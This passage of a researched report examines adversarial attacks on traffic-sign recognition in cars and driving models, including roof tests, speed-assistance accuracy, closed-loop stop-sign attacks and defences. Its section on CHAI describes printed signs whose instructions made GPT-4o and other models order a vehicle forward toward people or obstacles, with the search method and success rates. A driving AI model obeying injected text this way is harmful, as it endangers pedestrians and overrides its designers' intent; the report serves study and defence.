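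The measure also does not account for how late the car detects the sign. At 30 mph, a car that first detects a stop sign 10 metres away reaches it in three quarters of a second and would need roughly 13 metres of hard braking to stop, but the formula still counts the attack as a failure. RP2's 6.6 per cent may therefore understate the danger to a car that relies on its camera to find the junction.

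The team also tested the attacks on six detectors that the attacks were not designed for. The average success over frames was 39.1 per cent, and the system-level rate was 12.6 per cent. Oddly, RP2's system-level rate was 14.5 per cent, higher than the 6.6 per cent it achieved with full knowledge of the detector. Applying the formula to RP2's average rate at each distance would give a much lower figure, so the detectors presumably differed a great deal. A few may have missed the sign at nearly every distance while others usually found it, much as C2 was fooled every time and the other cars were never fooled.

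Appearing attacks do better when success is measured at the system level. When the team tested both attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* with full knowledge of the detector, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing one. By the system-level measure, the appearing attack was about twice as successful, at 87.6 per cent against 45.1. On unfamiliar detectors, the appearing attack scored 64.2 per cent and the hiding attack 12.4.

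The system-level measure can also make a technical advance look unimportant. *Seeing isn't Believing* had introduced nesting one design inside another, the inner for short range and the outer for long range. Nesting raised the average success of RP2's appearing attack from under 70 to over 80 per cent of frames. But the system-level rate was already 98.2 per cent without nesting, so it could rise by at most 1.8 percentage points.

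### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues suggest that memorisation may be one major factor in the low success rate on the cars, and their rescored transfer rate of 12.6 per cent is fairly close to the 6.67 per cent they measured. The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it had no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which did have it. With four cars, this pattern could easily be chance, but something other than memory must have protected C1.

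The patterns may not have transferred to C1's network, which would then have recognised the sign in nearly every frame. The way the team judged stop signs may also have contributed to the result. An attack had arguably failed if C1 displayed the sign at any time before passing it, even though C1 did not keep the sign in memory once it stopped detecting it. The researchers could not see the car's results for single frames, so they could not separate these causes.

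The slow approach probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. If it needs one second to store a sign, it has about 13 chances, and an attack that works 80 per cent of the time in each one-second segment would hide the sign on only 5 per cent of approaches. At 35 mph, the car has about two chances, and the same attack would succeed on about 65 per cent of approaches. If memory was the main obstacle, some of the attacks that failed on the roof might work at normal speed. The two attacks on C2 look stronger because they succeeded despite the extra time.

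The formulas also treat the segments as independent, although the same sticker, light and network are present throughout the approach. In the example of 80 per cent success in five segments, if the attack worked in every segment on four approaches out of five and in none on the fifth, hiding and appearing would both succeed 80 per cent of the time. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, so hiding is likely to be easier than the formulas suggest, and appearing harder.

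The formula also simplifies how a car stores a sign, because it treats an attack that hides the sign in 90 per cent of a segment's frames as having a 10 per cent chance of failing in that segment. But a car that stores a sign only after several detections in a row might never store one that it detects in every tenth frame. It would be easier to hide a sign from such a car than the formula suggests, and harder to fool the car with a sign that appears only now and then.

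Maps probably don't explain the failures, because the team had put up the signs temporarily on a roof and no map contained them. The researchers also found no mention of any source other than the camera for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, including all those tested. Makers may also tune some functions differently from others. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's stop-sign function might be easy to fool because its designers wanted few false alarms, or because it used older software, but they could not check either explanation.

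### Attacks the roof tests left out

The roof tests covered only hiding attacks, so the claim that appearing attacks are the greater threat to cars is based on the formula and on tests with research detectors. Other evidence from vehicles supports the claim, but there is little of it. Wang and colleagues list two earlier papers on appearing attacks against a production vehicle, one on an unnamed model in 2022 and one on a Tesla in 2024, and the researchers told them that each attack had been tried only once. In 2025, Ma and colleagues reported success on two brands with patterns that resemble adverts. At least two systems also responded to phantom signs that appeared only briefly, though these were plain pictures that people could read too.

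The test also did not cover attacks that make a car read one sign as another, like those of Morgulis and McAfee. Whether they succeed would depend on what the car does when a later reading contradicts the stored one. If the new reading replaces the old, an attack on a speed-limit sign only has to work close to the sign, where the car last sees it. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work at long range, where a small change is harder for the camera to pick up.

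A more important limit is that Wang and colleagues tried only one pattern per attack for each substitute detector and type of sign. That measures how well published attacks transfer without further work, but a determined attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and keep trying. Morgulis and colleagues screened 1,500 designs before they printed any, and McAfee found its strip of tape by experimenting on the car itself. Six failed patterns do not rule out success through repeated attempts, because even if one pattern in five worked on a given car, six in a row would fail about a quarter of the time.

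## Whether a misread sign makes a car drive dangerously

Misreading a 50 sign as an 80 can do harm only if the driver or the car acts on the error. If the car only displays the limit, the driver decides whether to believe it. If cruise control sets its speed from the sign, the car may speed up or brake before the driver notices. In a self-driving car, the reading goes to software that plans the whole manoeuvre.

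### Cars that only display the limit

If a car misreads a sign and displays a speed limit of 80 in a residential street, the driver can compare it with the houses, the speed of other traffic and often the sign itself. The error is then harmless unless the driver relies on the display instead of looking at signs.

Reading a speed limit too low has a different effect from reading it too high. Under the European Commission's rules for speed assistance, a car that warns with sound must flash a signal within 1.5 seconds of the driver exceeding the limit it has read. It adds the sound after three to six seconds, depending on how far the driver is over the limit, and the sound may last no more than five seconds. If the car reads a 50 sign as 30, a driver doing 50 gets a needless warning. If it reads the sign as 80, a driver doing 70 gets no warning and is about as safe as in a car without speed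 assistance.

Needless warnings do harm indirectly, because drivers switch the system off. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed more than 1,500 British drivers and found that 54 per cent turned off at least one assistance feature at least some of the time. Speed assistance was the most unpopular feature, and 46 per cent turned it off. The system can't help those drivers when they really are speeding. In the United States, 11,288 people died in speed-related crashes in 2024, according to IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), which American insurers use to test and rate these systems.

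### Cars that adjust their speed

*Vehicle Assistance* (2025), a test protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, covers cruise control that sets its speed from the detected limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. If the driver has to confirm each new limit, they check every reading before the car acts on it. Otherwise, they have to notice a misread sign from the way the car moves.

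A car that reads a speed limit as higher than it is will accelerate. In dense traffic, the vehicle in front limits the car's speed, because adaptive cruise control also keeps a distance from that vehicle. On an empty road, only the driver, the map or a plausibility rule can catch the error.

A car that reads the speed limit as too low will slow down, and the danger is that a vehicle behind will hit it. The European rules cap the deceleration of the speed-control function at 3 metres per second squared. If a car at 120 km/h misread a pattern as a 5 km/h limit, as in the example by Ma and colleagues, it would lose about 11 km/h each second. A driver who took two seconds to override it by pressing the accelerator would have slowed to 98 km/h. This braking is much gentler than an emergency stop, but still dangerous with a lorry close behind. The cap does not necessarily apply to cruise control,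 for which a manufacturer may provide warnings instead.

### What a map can and cannot catch

A map gives the car a second source of information besides its camera. ETSC, a road-safety group in Brussels, circulated a draft of the European rules with its suggested changes. The draft describes the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable in real driving. Under the final rules, makers must explain to the approval authority which sensors and maps they use, and offer owners free map updates at least once a year until the car is seven years old. American cars may have less of this protection, because most of the makers' documents that Wang and colleagues checked mention only the camera.

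But a car cannot always choose its map over its camera, because roadworks bring temporary limits that no map contains. In the European approval test, the testers put up at least three different speed-limit signs that are missing from the car's map, and the car must show each new limit in time. A car that always relied on its map would fail, unless it got the limit from another source, such as other vehicles.

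An attacker can exploit this, because a car that accepts a temporary 30 sign on a road mapped as 80 has no obvious basis for rejecting an altered sign that it reads as 30. A false high limit should be easier to catch, since roadworks rarely raise a limit. A cautious designer could let the camera lower the mapped limit but not raise it. That rule would fail wherever authorities had raised the limit since the last map update, but the car would then only drive too slowly.

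### How often cars on sale show the wrong limit

The European road test covers 400 km, and a car passes if it shows the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance. It can therefore show the wrong limit for up to 40 km and still pass. Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the driving must be in darkness.

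Measuring by distance gives little weight to short zones. Suppose 25 of the route's 100 speed-limit zones are villages, each half a kilometre long. A car that missed the limit in every village would be wrong for only 12.5 km, or about 3 per cent of the distance, even though it failed at a quarter of the changes. People would also be most likely to cross the road in those villages.

Thatcham Research, a British centre that assesses vehicles for insurers, measured both kinds of accuracy in 2026. Its testers drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles on many types of road and recorded whether each car showed the right limit each time it changed. The table gives the results reported in Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

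| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit when it changed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars met the European standard by distance, but the best was wrong at about one change of speed limit in ten and the worst at one in four. The two columns also show roughly how long the errors lasted. If every wrong stretch began at a missed change, the MG's average wrong stretch was about a third as long as the average stretch between changes, and the BMW's about a sixth. Many errors therefore ended fairly soon, perhaps at the next sign. In some cases, the car may have displayed the correct limit late.

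The size of the errors matters too. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. A car that sets its speed from the sign may therefore not be the safest even if it makes the fewest errors.

Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all the cars sometimes showed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warned that such readings could cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car whose cruise control follows them. Al-Ani wants cars to filter out any limit that the country does not use. This simple check would catch the 5 km/h pattern on a motorway but not a 30 that the car reads as 60, because both are real limits. An attacker who knew about the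 filter would therefore choose a real limit.

The published causes include recognition errors and poor map data. Al-Ani said that the Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and that it had trouble with LED signs, which suggests a recognition problem. According to Business Motoring's *Too low a BYD in ADAS safety tests*, Euro NCAP found that the speed assistance in the BYD Atto 3 did not interpret road signs correctly, which also suggests a recognition problem. Neither report describes a car that had the right limit but planned the wrong speed.

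Official ratings can miss these weaknesses. Euro NCAP has engineers drive a car for 60 miles on mixed roads and then tests it on a track. It called the speed assistance in the 2024 MG ZS "adequate", according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Thatcham's drives were much longer, but they covered only three models in one country, so results could vary more among other cars.

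### Stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system

The European rules let a manufacturer switch speed assistance off while an automated system controls the speed, so these accuracy figures do not apply to self-driving cars. The best evidence about such cars comes from closed-loop tests, in which a vehicle steers or brakes according to the recognition result and its movement determines what the camera records next.

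Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a whole driving system break the law. The same group later ran the tests on four cars on sale. Its simulation worked as follows:

1. Print altered stop signs at full size, place them at the roadside and film them from the driving lane at distances from 45 down to 4 metres.
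2. Run a detector on the film and calculate how often it finds the sign in each of nine distance ranges.
3. Let a simulated car approach a stop sign, and delete the detector's reports at random at the rate measured for that distance.
4. Pass the remaining reports to software for tracking, planning and control, and record whether the car crosses the stop line.

The planner came from Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. The team tested RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* and the 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues in five pairings with four detectors, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks had hidden the sign in 45 per cent of frames on average and 71.2 per cent at most. But wherever the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign, it never crossed the stop line at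 an altered one.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by the tracker. A tracker starts to follow a sign after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a run of misses. The attack therefore has to keep the sign hidden before the car reaches its last chance to brake, which at speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ comes at a distance of

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, stops in about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres from a sign altered by the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack, one of the detectors still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. If a tracker drops a sign after five misses in a row, and the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in any given five frames is $0.096^5$, or about one in 120,000. The tracker would therefore still have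 the sign when the car had to brake.

The average success rate of 71.2 per cent for RP2 on the detector YOLO v2 was also misleading, because it is a plain average over nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 never found even the unaltered sign, so almost all of the attack's apparent success there came from the detector's short range. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers reduced detection only within the last 10 metres, which at 25 mph is too late to matter. The group reused these rates for RP2 in its study of cars on sale, so the detector's short range probably also explains the attack's near-perfect record beyond 20 metres in that study.

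### Attacks designed around the braking distance

The team then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. They first changed how often each sign size was used when training the program to hide the sign, because earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in a camera of focal length $f$ with a width of $s = fL/D$. At constant speed, the car takes the same number of pictures per metre, but the sign grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. The number of frames at each size is therefore proportional to $1/s^2$, so a width of 30 pixels occurs about four times as often as one of 60.

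The second change was to ignore distances that do not affect the outcome. The new program designs its pattern to work only between the farthest point at which the detector can find an unaltered sign and the last point at which the car can still stop, so the pattern no longer has to work at close range.

The table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line under the original and the redesigned attacks. Cells are blank for speeds at which the team reported no comparison, because the car did not stop reliably for an unaltered sign.

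| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 0%, then 100% | | |
| Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLO v3 | 0%, then 40% | 0%, then 100% | |
| Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLO v5 | 0%, then 10% | 0%, then 80% | 0%, then 100% |

The share of frames in which the attacks hid the sign rose much less, for example from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent on YOLO v5. A modest improvement at the right distance was enough to change the outcome completely. The 10 per cent result at 25 mph also needed an extra term in the calculation to smooth the pattern.

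Higher speed helps the attacker because the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where a sticker hides it more easily. Gentle braking has the same effect. At 35 mph, a car needs about 36 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3.4 metres per second squared, compared with 20 metres if it brakes hard. With gentle braking, even the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another. With hard braking, it caused none with either setting. The finding that published attacks never work on a whole system therefore depends on the tracker and braking settings.

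The simulation probably made the attacks look weaker than they are by deleting detections independently from frame to frame. Real misses come in runs, and a run of misses makes a tracker drop a sign. Other assumptions helped the attacker. The attacker knew the detector's weights, the car's tracker dropped signs far sooner than some cars on sale do, and the car had no independent record of where the stop signs were. Wang and colleagues say that the effect on real self-driving systems remains unclear.

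A newer test supports the finding about speed. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, put a patch made by the redesigned method on a stop sign in another simulator. Their car began to stop once it detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for an unaltered sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, a car without added protection missed more stops as its speed rose.

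They also adjusted the patch's brightness to be closer to its surroundings, which weakened the attack. At 40 km/h, the unprotected car still missed over half of the stops with a partial adjustment and more than a tenth with a full one. Running the detector less often made little difference to this car, probably because extra frames help little when the patch hides the sign in nearly all of them.

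Other closed-loop tests are less informative about attacks because they used very simple cars or interventions. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car drove at 85 km/h and braked as soon as its detector was confident enough of a stop sign. It stopped for the unaltered sign and drove past the altered one. The car had no tracker, map or memory to correct the detector's error, so it was bound to drive past any stop sign the detector missed.

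*RACF* (2026) describes trials with a physical vehicle. Once the vehicle was steadily detecting the stop sign, the researchers laid a patch over the sign in the camera image for between half a second and three seconds, while the vehicle should have been braking. In preliminary runs, success depended mainly on how much of the sign the patch covered. This suggests that the patch worked largely by hiding the sign, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an attacker hardly needs a calculated pattern. A car that remembered the sign would have kept braking despite the patch.

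### Errors that the rest of the car overrules

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition without changing the programs' code. They put adversarial patches on the road surface instead of on signs, but the tests show which wrong outputs the rest of a driving system can catch. One set was meant to stop the car, and another to steer it out of its lane.

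The stopping patches worked on all three programs. With one of them, TCP, the car stopped in each of three trials, while a patch of random noise had no effect. The steering patches failed every time at first. They changed the network's proposed direction, but TCP and a second program, NEAT, compare that direction with the next point on a satellite-navigation route and steer towards the route if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT still made the turn without the rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the error.

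The program could detect a wrong turn by comparing it with the route. The route does not show whether the road ahead is clear, so the program cannot use it to reject a sudden stop. For the same reason, a false stop sign may be hard to overrule unless the car also has a map of real stop signs. In the tests by the team at Ben-Gurion University, for example, a Tesla stopped for a stop sign in a billboard advert. A missed stop sign is easier to catch in principle, since a map can record where the junctions are.

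Other sensors offer limited help when the camera misreads a sign. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can detect a crossing car or a pedestrian even if the camera has missed the stop sign, and the car may then brake in time. But lidar cannot use a sign's shape to check the speed limit, because 50 and 80 signs have the same shape. The closed-loop studies of stop signs measured how often cars crossed the line, not how often they crashed, and many of the cars that crossed would not have hit anything.

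### Whether an altered sign has caused a crash

None of these experiments and road tests reports a crash, or a malicious incident on a public road, traced to an adversarially altered sign. They were very unlikely to find one, because they studied simulated cars, prepared signs and accuracy in ordinary driving. They did not search crash reports, police records, recall notices or regulators' investigations of cars that disobeyed signs, so such a case may exist.

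Ordinary errors are common but scattered over many roads, whereas an attacker can cause the same error repeatedly at a chosen junction. An attack might also be hard to recognise afterwards. A driver whose car showed 80 beside an altered 50 sign would probably assume it was an ordinary fault. Investigators would need the sign itself or the camera's pictures to tell the difference, and someone could remove a sticker before anyone examined the sign.

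## Driving models that read the words on signs

A network with a fixed list of 43 signs can output only those 43 labels, so if it is shown a no-lorries sign with "500 metres ahead" beneath it, it will omit the distance. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can in principle report the whole message. Some experimental driving systems also let such a model choose the manoeuvre.

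Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of attacks on these systems, write the model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the camera picture and $p$ is the prompt, the written instructions and questions from the system's designers. The vision encoder $f_v$ and the tokenizer $f_t$ convert the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers in a shared form. The language model $f_l$ processes both lists together and writes the answer $y$. In DriveLM, a research system, the model receives six pictures from cameras around the car and answers a series of questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead. It then outputs an action, such as braking or turning left.

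Because the model processes the whole scene, it might detect that a 5 km/h limit is implausible on a motorway. But it also uses words anywhere in the picture, including on a poster or a shirt, to choose the manoeuvre. A sign classifier might mistake the poster for a road sign, but it cannot follow instructions written on it.

### How well these models identify signs

General-purpose models do badly on the German benchmark without specific training on signs. Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Visual Classification*, gave several of them one picture from each of 901 tracks and the list of 43 classes. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, chose the right class for 65.97 per cent of the pictures, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL Max for 39.88 per cent. The pictures came from the benchmark's public training set, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those from the contest.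 GPT-4o may also have seen some of the pictures during its own training, which would inflate its score.

GPT-4o seemed to have learned what German signs look like. When the researchers told it a sign's class and asked about features such as shape and colour, it answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly. When it had to work out the class by answering the same kind of questions in sequence, its accuracy was only 50.1 per cent, partly because one early mistake ruled out the right class.

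Without training on signs, models that match pictures with captions did no better. A small version of CLIP scored 41.1 per cent in *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), and a version of SigLIP, a similar model from Google, scored 64.46 per cent in *MIEB* (2025). The table compares these results with those of models trained on signs.

| Model | Training on signs | Correct on German signs | Source |
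|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA committee | German benchmark | 99.46% | Stallkamp and colleagues |
| Best conventional network | Signs from outside Germany | 94.97% | Zhao and colleagues |
| CLIP, larger version | Signs from outside Germany | 94.32% | Zhao and colleagues |
| LLaVA | Signs from outside Germany | 90.09% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | None for this test | 65.97% | Elmansoury and colleagues |
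| SigLIP | None for this test | 64.46% | *MIEB* |
| CLIP, small version | None for this test | 41.1% | *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* |

Training makes an even bigger difference on the worldwide TS-1M collection, which has many more categories. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA, three older vision-language models, identified 7 to 14 per cent of its signs when given only the category names. After training on the collection, they scored 94.1 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for the best conventional network. LLaVA needed about 700 times as much computation per picture as that network and was slightly less accurate.

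The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. CLIP, trained on category names alone, identified 95.5 per cent of the signs. Adding descriptions of each sign's usual setting and the rule it expresses was meant to help, but it lowered CLIP's accuracy to 67.4 per cent. Training with the descriptions removed the problem, and LLaVA then reached 97.0 per cent, the best score in the comparison.

The models do much better on clean pictures. Many small vision-language models recognised signs in computer-generated scenes about as well as people, according to *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), though its evidence on people is only indicative. In *SignRAG*, Zhu (2025) had one model describe a sign in words, searched a database of official designs for the closest matches, and had a language model choose among them. The method was right for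 95.58 per cent of ideal reference images but only 82.45 per cent of pictures from real roads. It needs no training on signs, so an operator could presumably add a new sign by adding its design to the database.

The strongest argument for these models is that no fixed list can cover some signs, such as a board with several lanes, arrows and supplementary text. Even for these signs, general training is not enough. *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) shows examples in which two large open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted arrows or assigned a U-turn ban to the wrong lane. The Huawei researchers trained much smaller models to break a sign into parts with separate functions, such as directions, lane rules and notices. They report large improvements from only 726 training examples.

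Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these tests, so the best current ones may score higher without training on signs. A carmaker would also train its model on signs. After such training, the best vision-language models identified somewhat more of the worldwide signs than conventional networks did, but slightly fewer of the German ones. Even CLIP needed more than four times the computation per picture of the best conventional network on the worldwide collection, so a small specialised network may still be more practical for reading ordinary signs on a car's own hardware. For traffic lights, a specialised model with 50 million weights beat general models with 7 to 35 billion on the main measures in *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026).

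### Text that the model treats as an instruction

Chatbots are vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, and a chatbot that reads the text may follow the instruction as if it came from the user. Burbano and colleagues tested whether a model that controls a vehicle would likewise follow an instruction printed on a sign.

People can read the sign too, so this is not an adversarial perturbation in the sense used so far. The model reads the words correctly but wrongly follows them as instructions. A driver who saw someone at a crossing holding a sign that told cars to drive on would look at the pedestrians first.

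The attacker in the study has no access to the model's weights but can send it pictures and see its answers. The attacker also knows the designers' prompt, which is a strong assumption for a commercial product. The aim is to find one sign that works in many pictures of a scene:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i,\pi)) = y_i^t\big]$$

The design $\pi$ consists of the sign's words and colours, and $g$ adds the sign to picture $I_i$. The bracket equals 1 if the model $f$ gives the attacker's chosen answer $y_i^t$, and 0 otherwise. A second language model proposed short phrases and revised them based on which had failed. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and colour, focusing on those that worked most often.

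The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a local computer, on three tasks:

- In emergency landing, a drone chooses between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one.
- In the search for a police car, a system called CloudTrack checks whether each car it sees matches a description, and the attacker labels an ordinary car.
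- In driving, DriveLM chooses the car's next action, and the attacker wants a different one, for example driving on while people cross.

The table shows the share of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The researchers had not used any of these pictures to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
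| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL on every task. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading of text. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to mislead. The signs account for only part of InternVL's figure for driving, because the model chose the attacker's action in a third of cases without any sign.

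The driving test used photographs from nuScenes, a public collection recorded on city streets, and the researchers added the signs by computer. The 81.9 per cent is therefore a rate of wrong answers about still scenes, not of collisions. The researchers counted as correct the action DriveLM had chosen most often in eleven runs without a sign. All the tasks together used little more than a hundred pictures.

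The landing task did have a closed-loop test, with a simulated drone. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs when there was one.

### Comparison with an earlier text attack

SceneTAP, an earlier method, uses a vision-language model to plan misleading text for a single picture and doesn't revise the text if it fails. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 6.3 per cent of landing pictures, while CHAI succeeded on 72.8 per cent of the same pictures. The gap was much smaller in the search for a police car, with 77 per cent for SceneTAP and 92 per cent for CHAI. CHAI also did better on the driving task. But CHAI had the advantage of many attempts, and its designers had to adapt SceneTAP to tasks it was not made for.

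A sign designed for one view also works less well in others. When the team designed a separate sign for each landing picture, the success rate rose to 84.4 per cent on those pictures but was only 48.4 per cent on new ones. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where the vehicle will be therefore does better with a sign designed for many views, as with the stickers in earlier sections.

The choice of words mattered most. In the trials meant to make DriveLM drive on, phrases from the list shown in plain colours already worked on GPT-4o in 66.2 per cent of cases, and choosing the colours by calculation raised this to 84.2 per cent. For the drone, the colours made a much bigger difference, raising success from 25.5 to 72.8 per cent. The team cannot fully explain this effect, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

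An attack that often works with plain lettering fits Gilmer and colleagues' description of a practical criminal much better than a sticker with a computed pattern does. But passers-by can read the lettering and may report it. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled DriveLM, so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby understand.

### The small robot car

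The researchers ran a physical test with a small robotic vehicle in the corridors of a university building. They placed a second vehicle in its path, so the right command was to stop, and printed signs meant to make the model output a command to go forward. They put the signs on the second vehicle or off to one side, and varied the lighting and positions.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
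|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the vehicle in front | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| To one side | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's command, apparently scored on photographs from the robot's camera. They show that the attack still works when the signs are printed, poorly lit or seen from different positions, at least indoors and at close range. They do not measure how often a vehicle would crash, and they provide little evidence about a sign that a car approaches at 50 km/h.

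### Computed patches against driving models

Models that read text may also be vulnerable to the older kind of attack, a calculated pattern with no readable message. Burbano and colleagues tried one on the landing task against a version of LLaVA, with full access to its weights. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the picture raised the rate of wrong answers only from 0 to 10 per cent. Even a patch covering 64 per cent, far too large to be practical, raised it only to 40 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to force a particular answer.

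Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues found a much stronger effect in *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (SAE International, 2026). They attacked Dolphins, a research model that answers questions about driving scenes, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their program needed no access to the model's weights. It tried many small variations of a patch, compared the meaning of the model's answers, and adjusted the patch towards the variations that worked best. Like the attacks on conventional detectors, it also averaged over viewing conditions.

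The patches were on bus shelters and motorway billboards, not on traffic signs. In one scenario they were meant to stop the model from noticing pedestrians at a crossing, and in the other to change its steering on a motorway. The attack succeeded in 76.0 per cent of cases overall and reduced pedestrian detection by 71.1 percentage points. Without a patch, the model chose an inappropriate action in 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of cases.

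The attack's success rate was 75 to 90 per cent at distances of 10 to 25 metres, and the errors lasted three to four seconds. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop even under hard braking, so an error at that range could come just when the car needs to start braking. The two studies differ in model, task and method, so they can't establish how vulnerable such models are in general. But the result for Dolphins shows that answering in words does not by itself protect a driving model from calculated patterns.

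### Whether context protects the car

Early trials by Burbano and colleagues offer some support for the idea that context helps. In two of them, somebody held up a sign telling the car to go, and DriveLM still chose to stop because people were crossing. But when the researchers changed only the colours of one of these signs, DriveLM obeyed it.

In the corridor test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then ordered the move because the sign appeared to indicate that it was safe. In another scene, it stopped for a real stop sign but turned left when the attacker's sign was also there. Both times, the model had identified the relevant facts but gave the text more weight. None of these tests included an absurd speed limit, so it is still unknown whether a vision-language model would reject a 5 km/h sign on a motorway.

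Ignoring all text outside official signs would block this attack but would also remove a reason for using such a model. Workers at roadworks sometimes direct traffic with handheld signs, and Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already struggle with them. It might be safer to keep a specialised classifier for ordinary signs and limit the language model to flagging doubtful readings or requesting a lower speed. An attacker could still cause needless braking but could not use a poster to make the car drive on.

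DriveLM, Dolphins and the robot car are research prototypes, and neither attack study tested a production car. GPT-4o is a commercial product, but nobody had trained it specifically to drive for these tests. A carmaker's own model could be more resistant, and an attacker would probably not know its prompt.

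## Whether defences make sign recognition dependable

A defence can make a sign classifier harder to fool, but it often makes it worse at reading ordinary signs, which are nearly all the signs a car encounters. Some defences need more computing power than a car can easily provide. Most defences tested on signs change the classifier's training or filter its input. Others compare its output with earlier frames or a map, and a few researchers have proposed changing the signs themselves.

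### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on photographs as the camera took them. Adversarial training adjusts them to lower the loss on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\; J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ from the permitted set $S$ that raises the loss most, with the weights $\theta$ fixed. The defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this highest loss low, on average, over the training pictures $x$ and their correct labels $y$. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the training program alternates between attack and training. For each batch, it alters the pictures with a few steps of projected gradient descent, then makes one training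 step on the altered pictures with their correct labels. With seven attack steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual, but the finished network runs at its normal speed.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested adversarial training on a classifier of 16 American signs, built to the same design as Eykholt and colleagues' LISA-CNN. After ordinary training, the classifier labelled 98.69 per cent of unaltered signs correctly, but only 24.65 per cent when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Adversarial training with changes of up to 16 steps lowered the first figure to 96.95 per cent but raised the second to 86.76 per cent, so the defence worked well against the kind of attack used in training.

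Adversarial training worked much less well against stickers. The researchers added calculated stickers to pictures of 40 stop signs, in the positions that Eykholt and colleagues had used. The ordinary network labelled 25 per cent of these pictures correctly, and the adversarially trained one 42.5 per cent.

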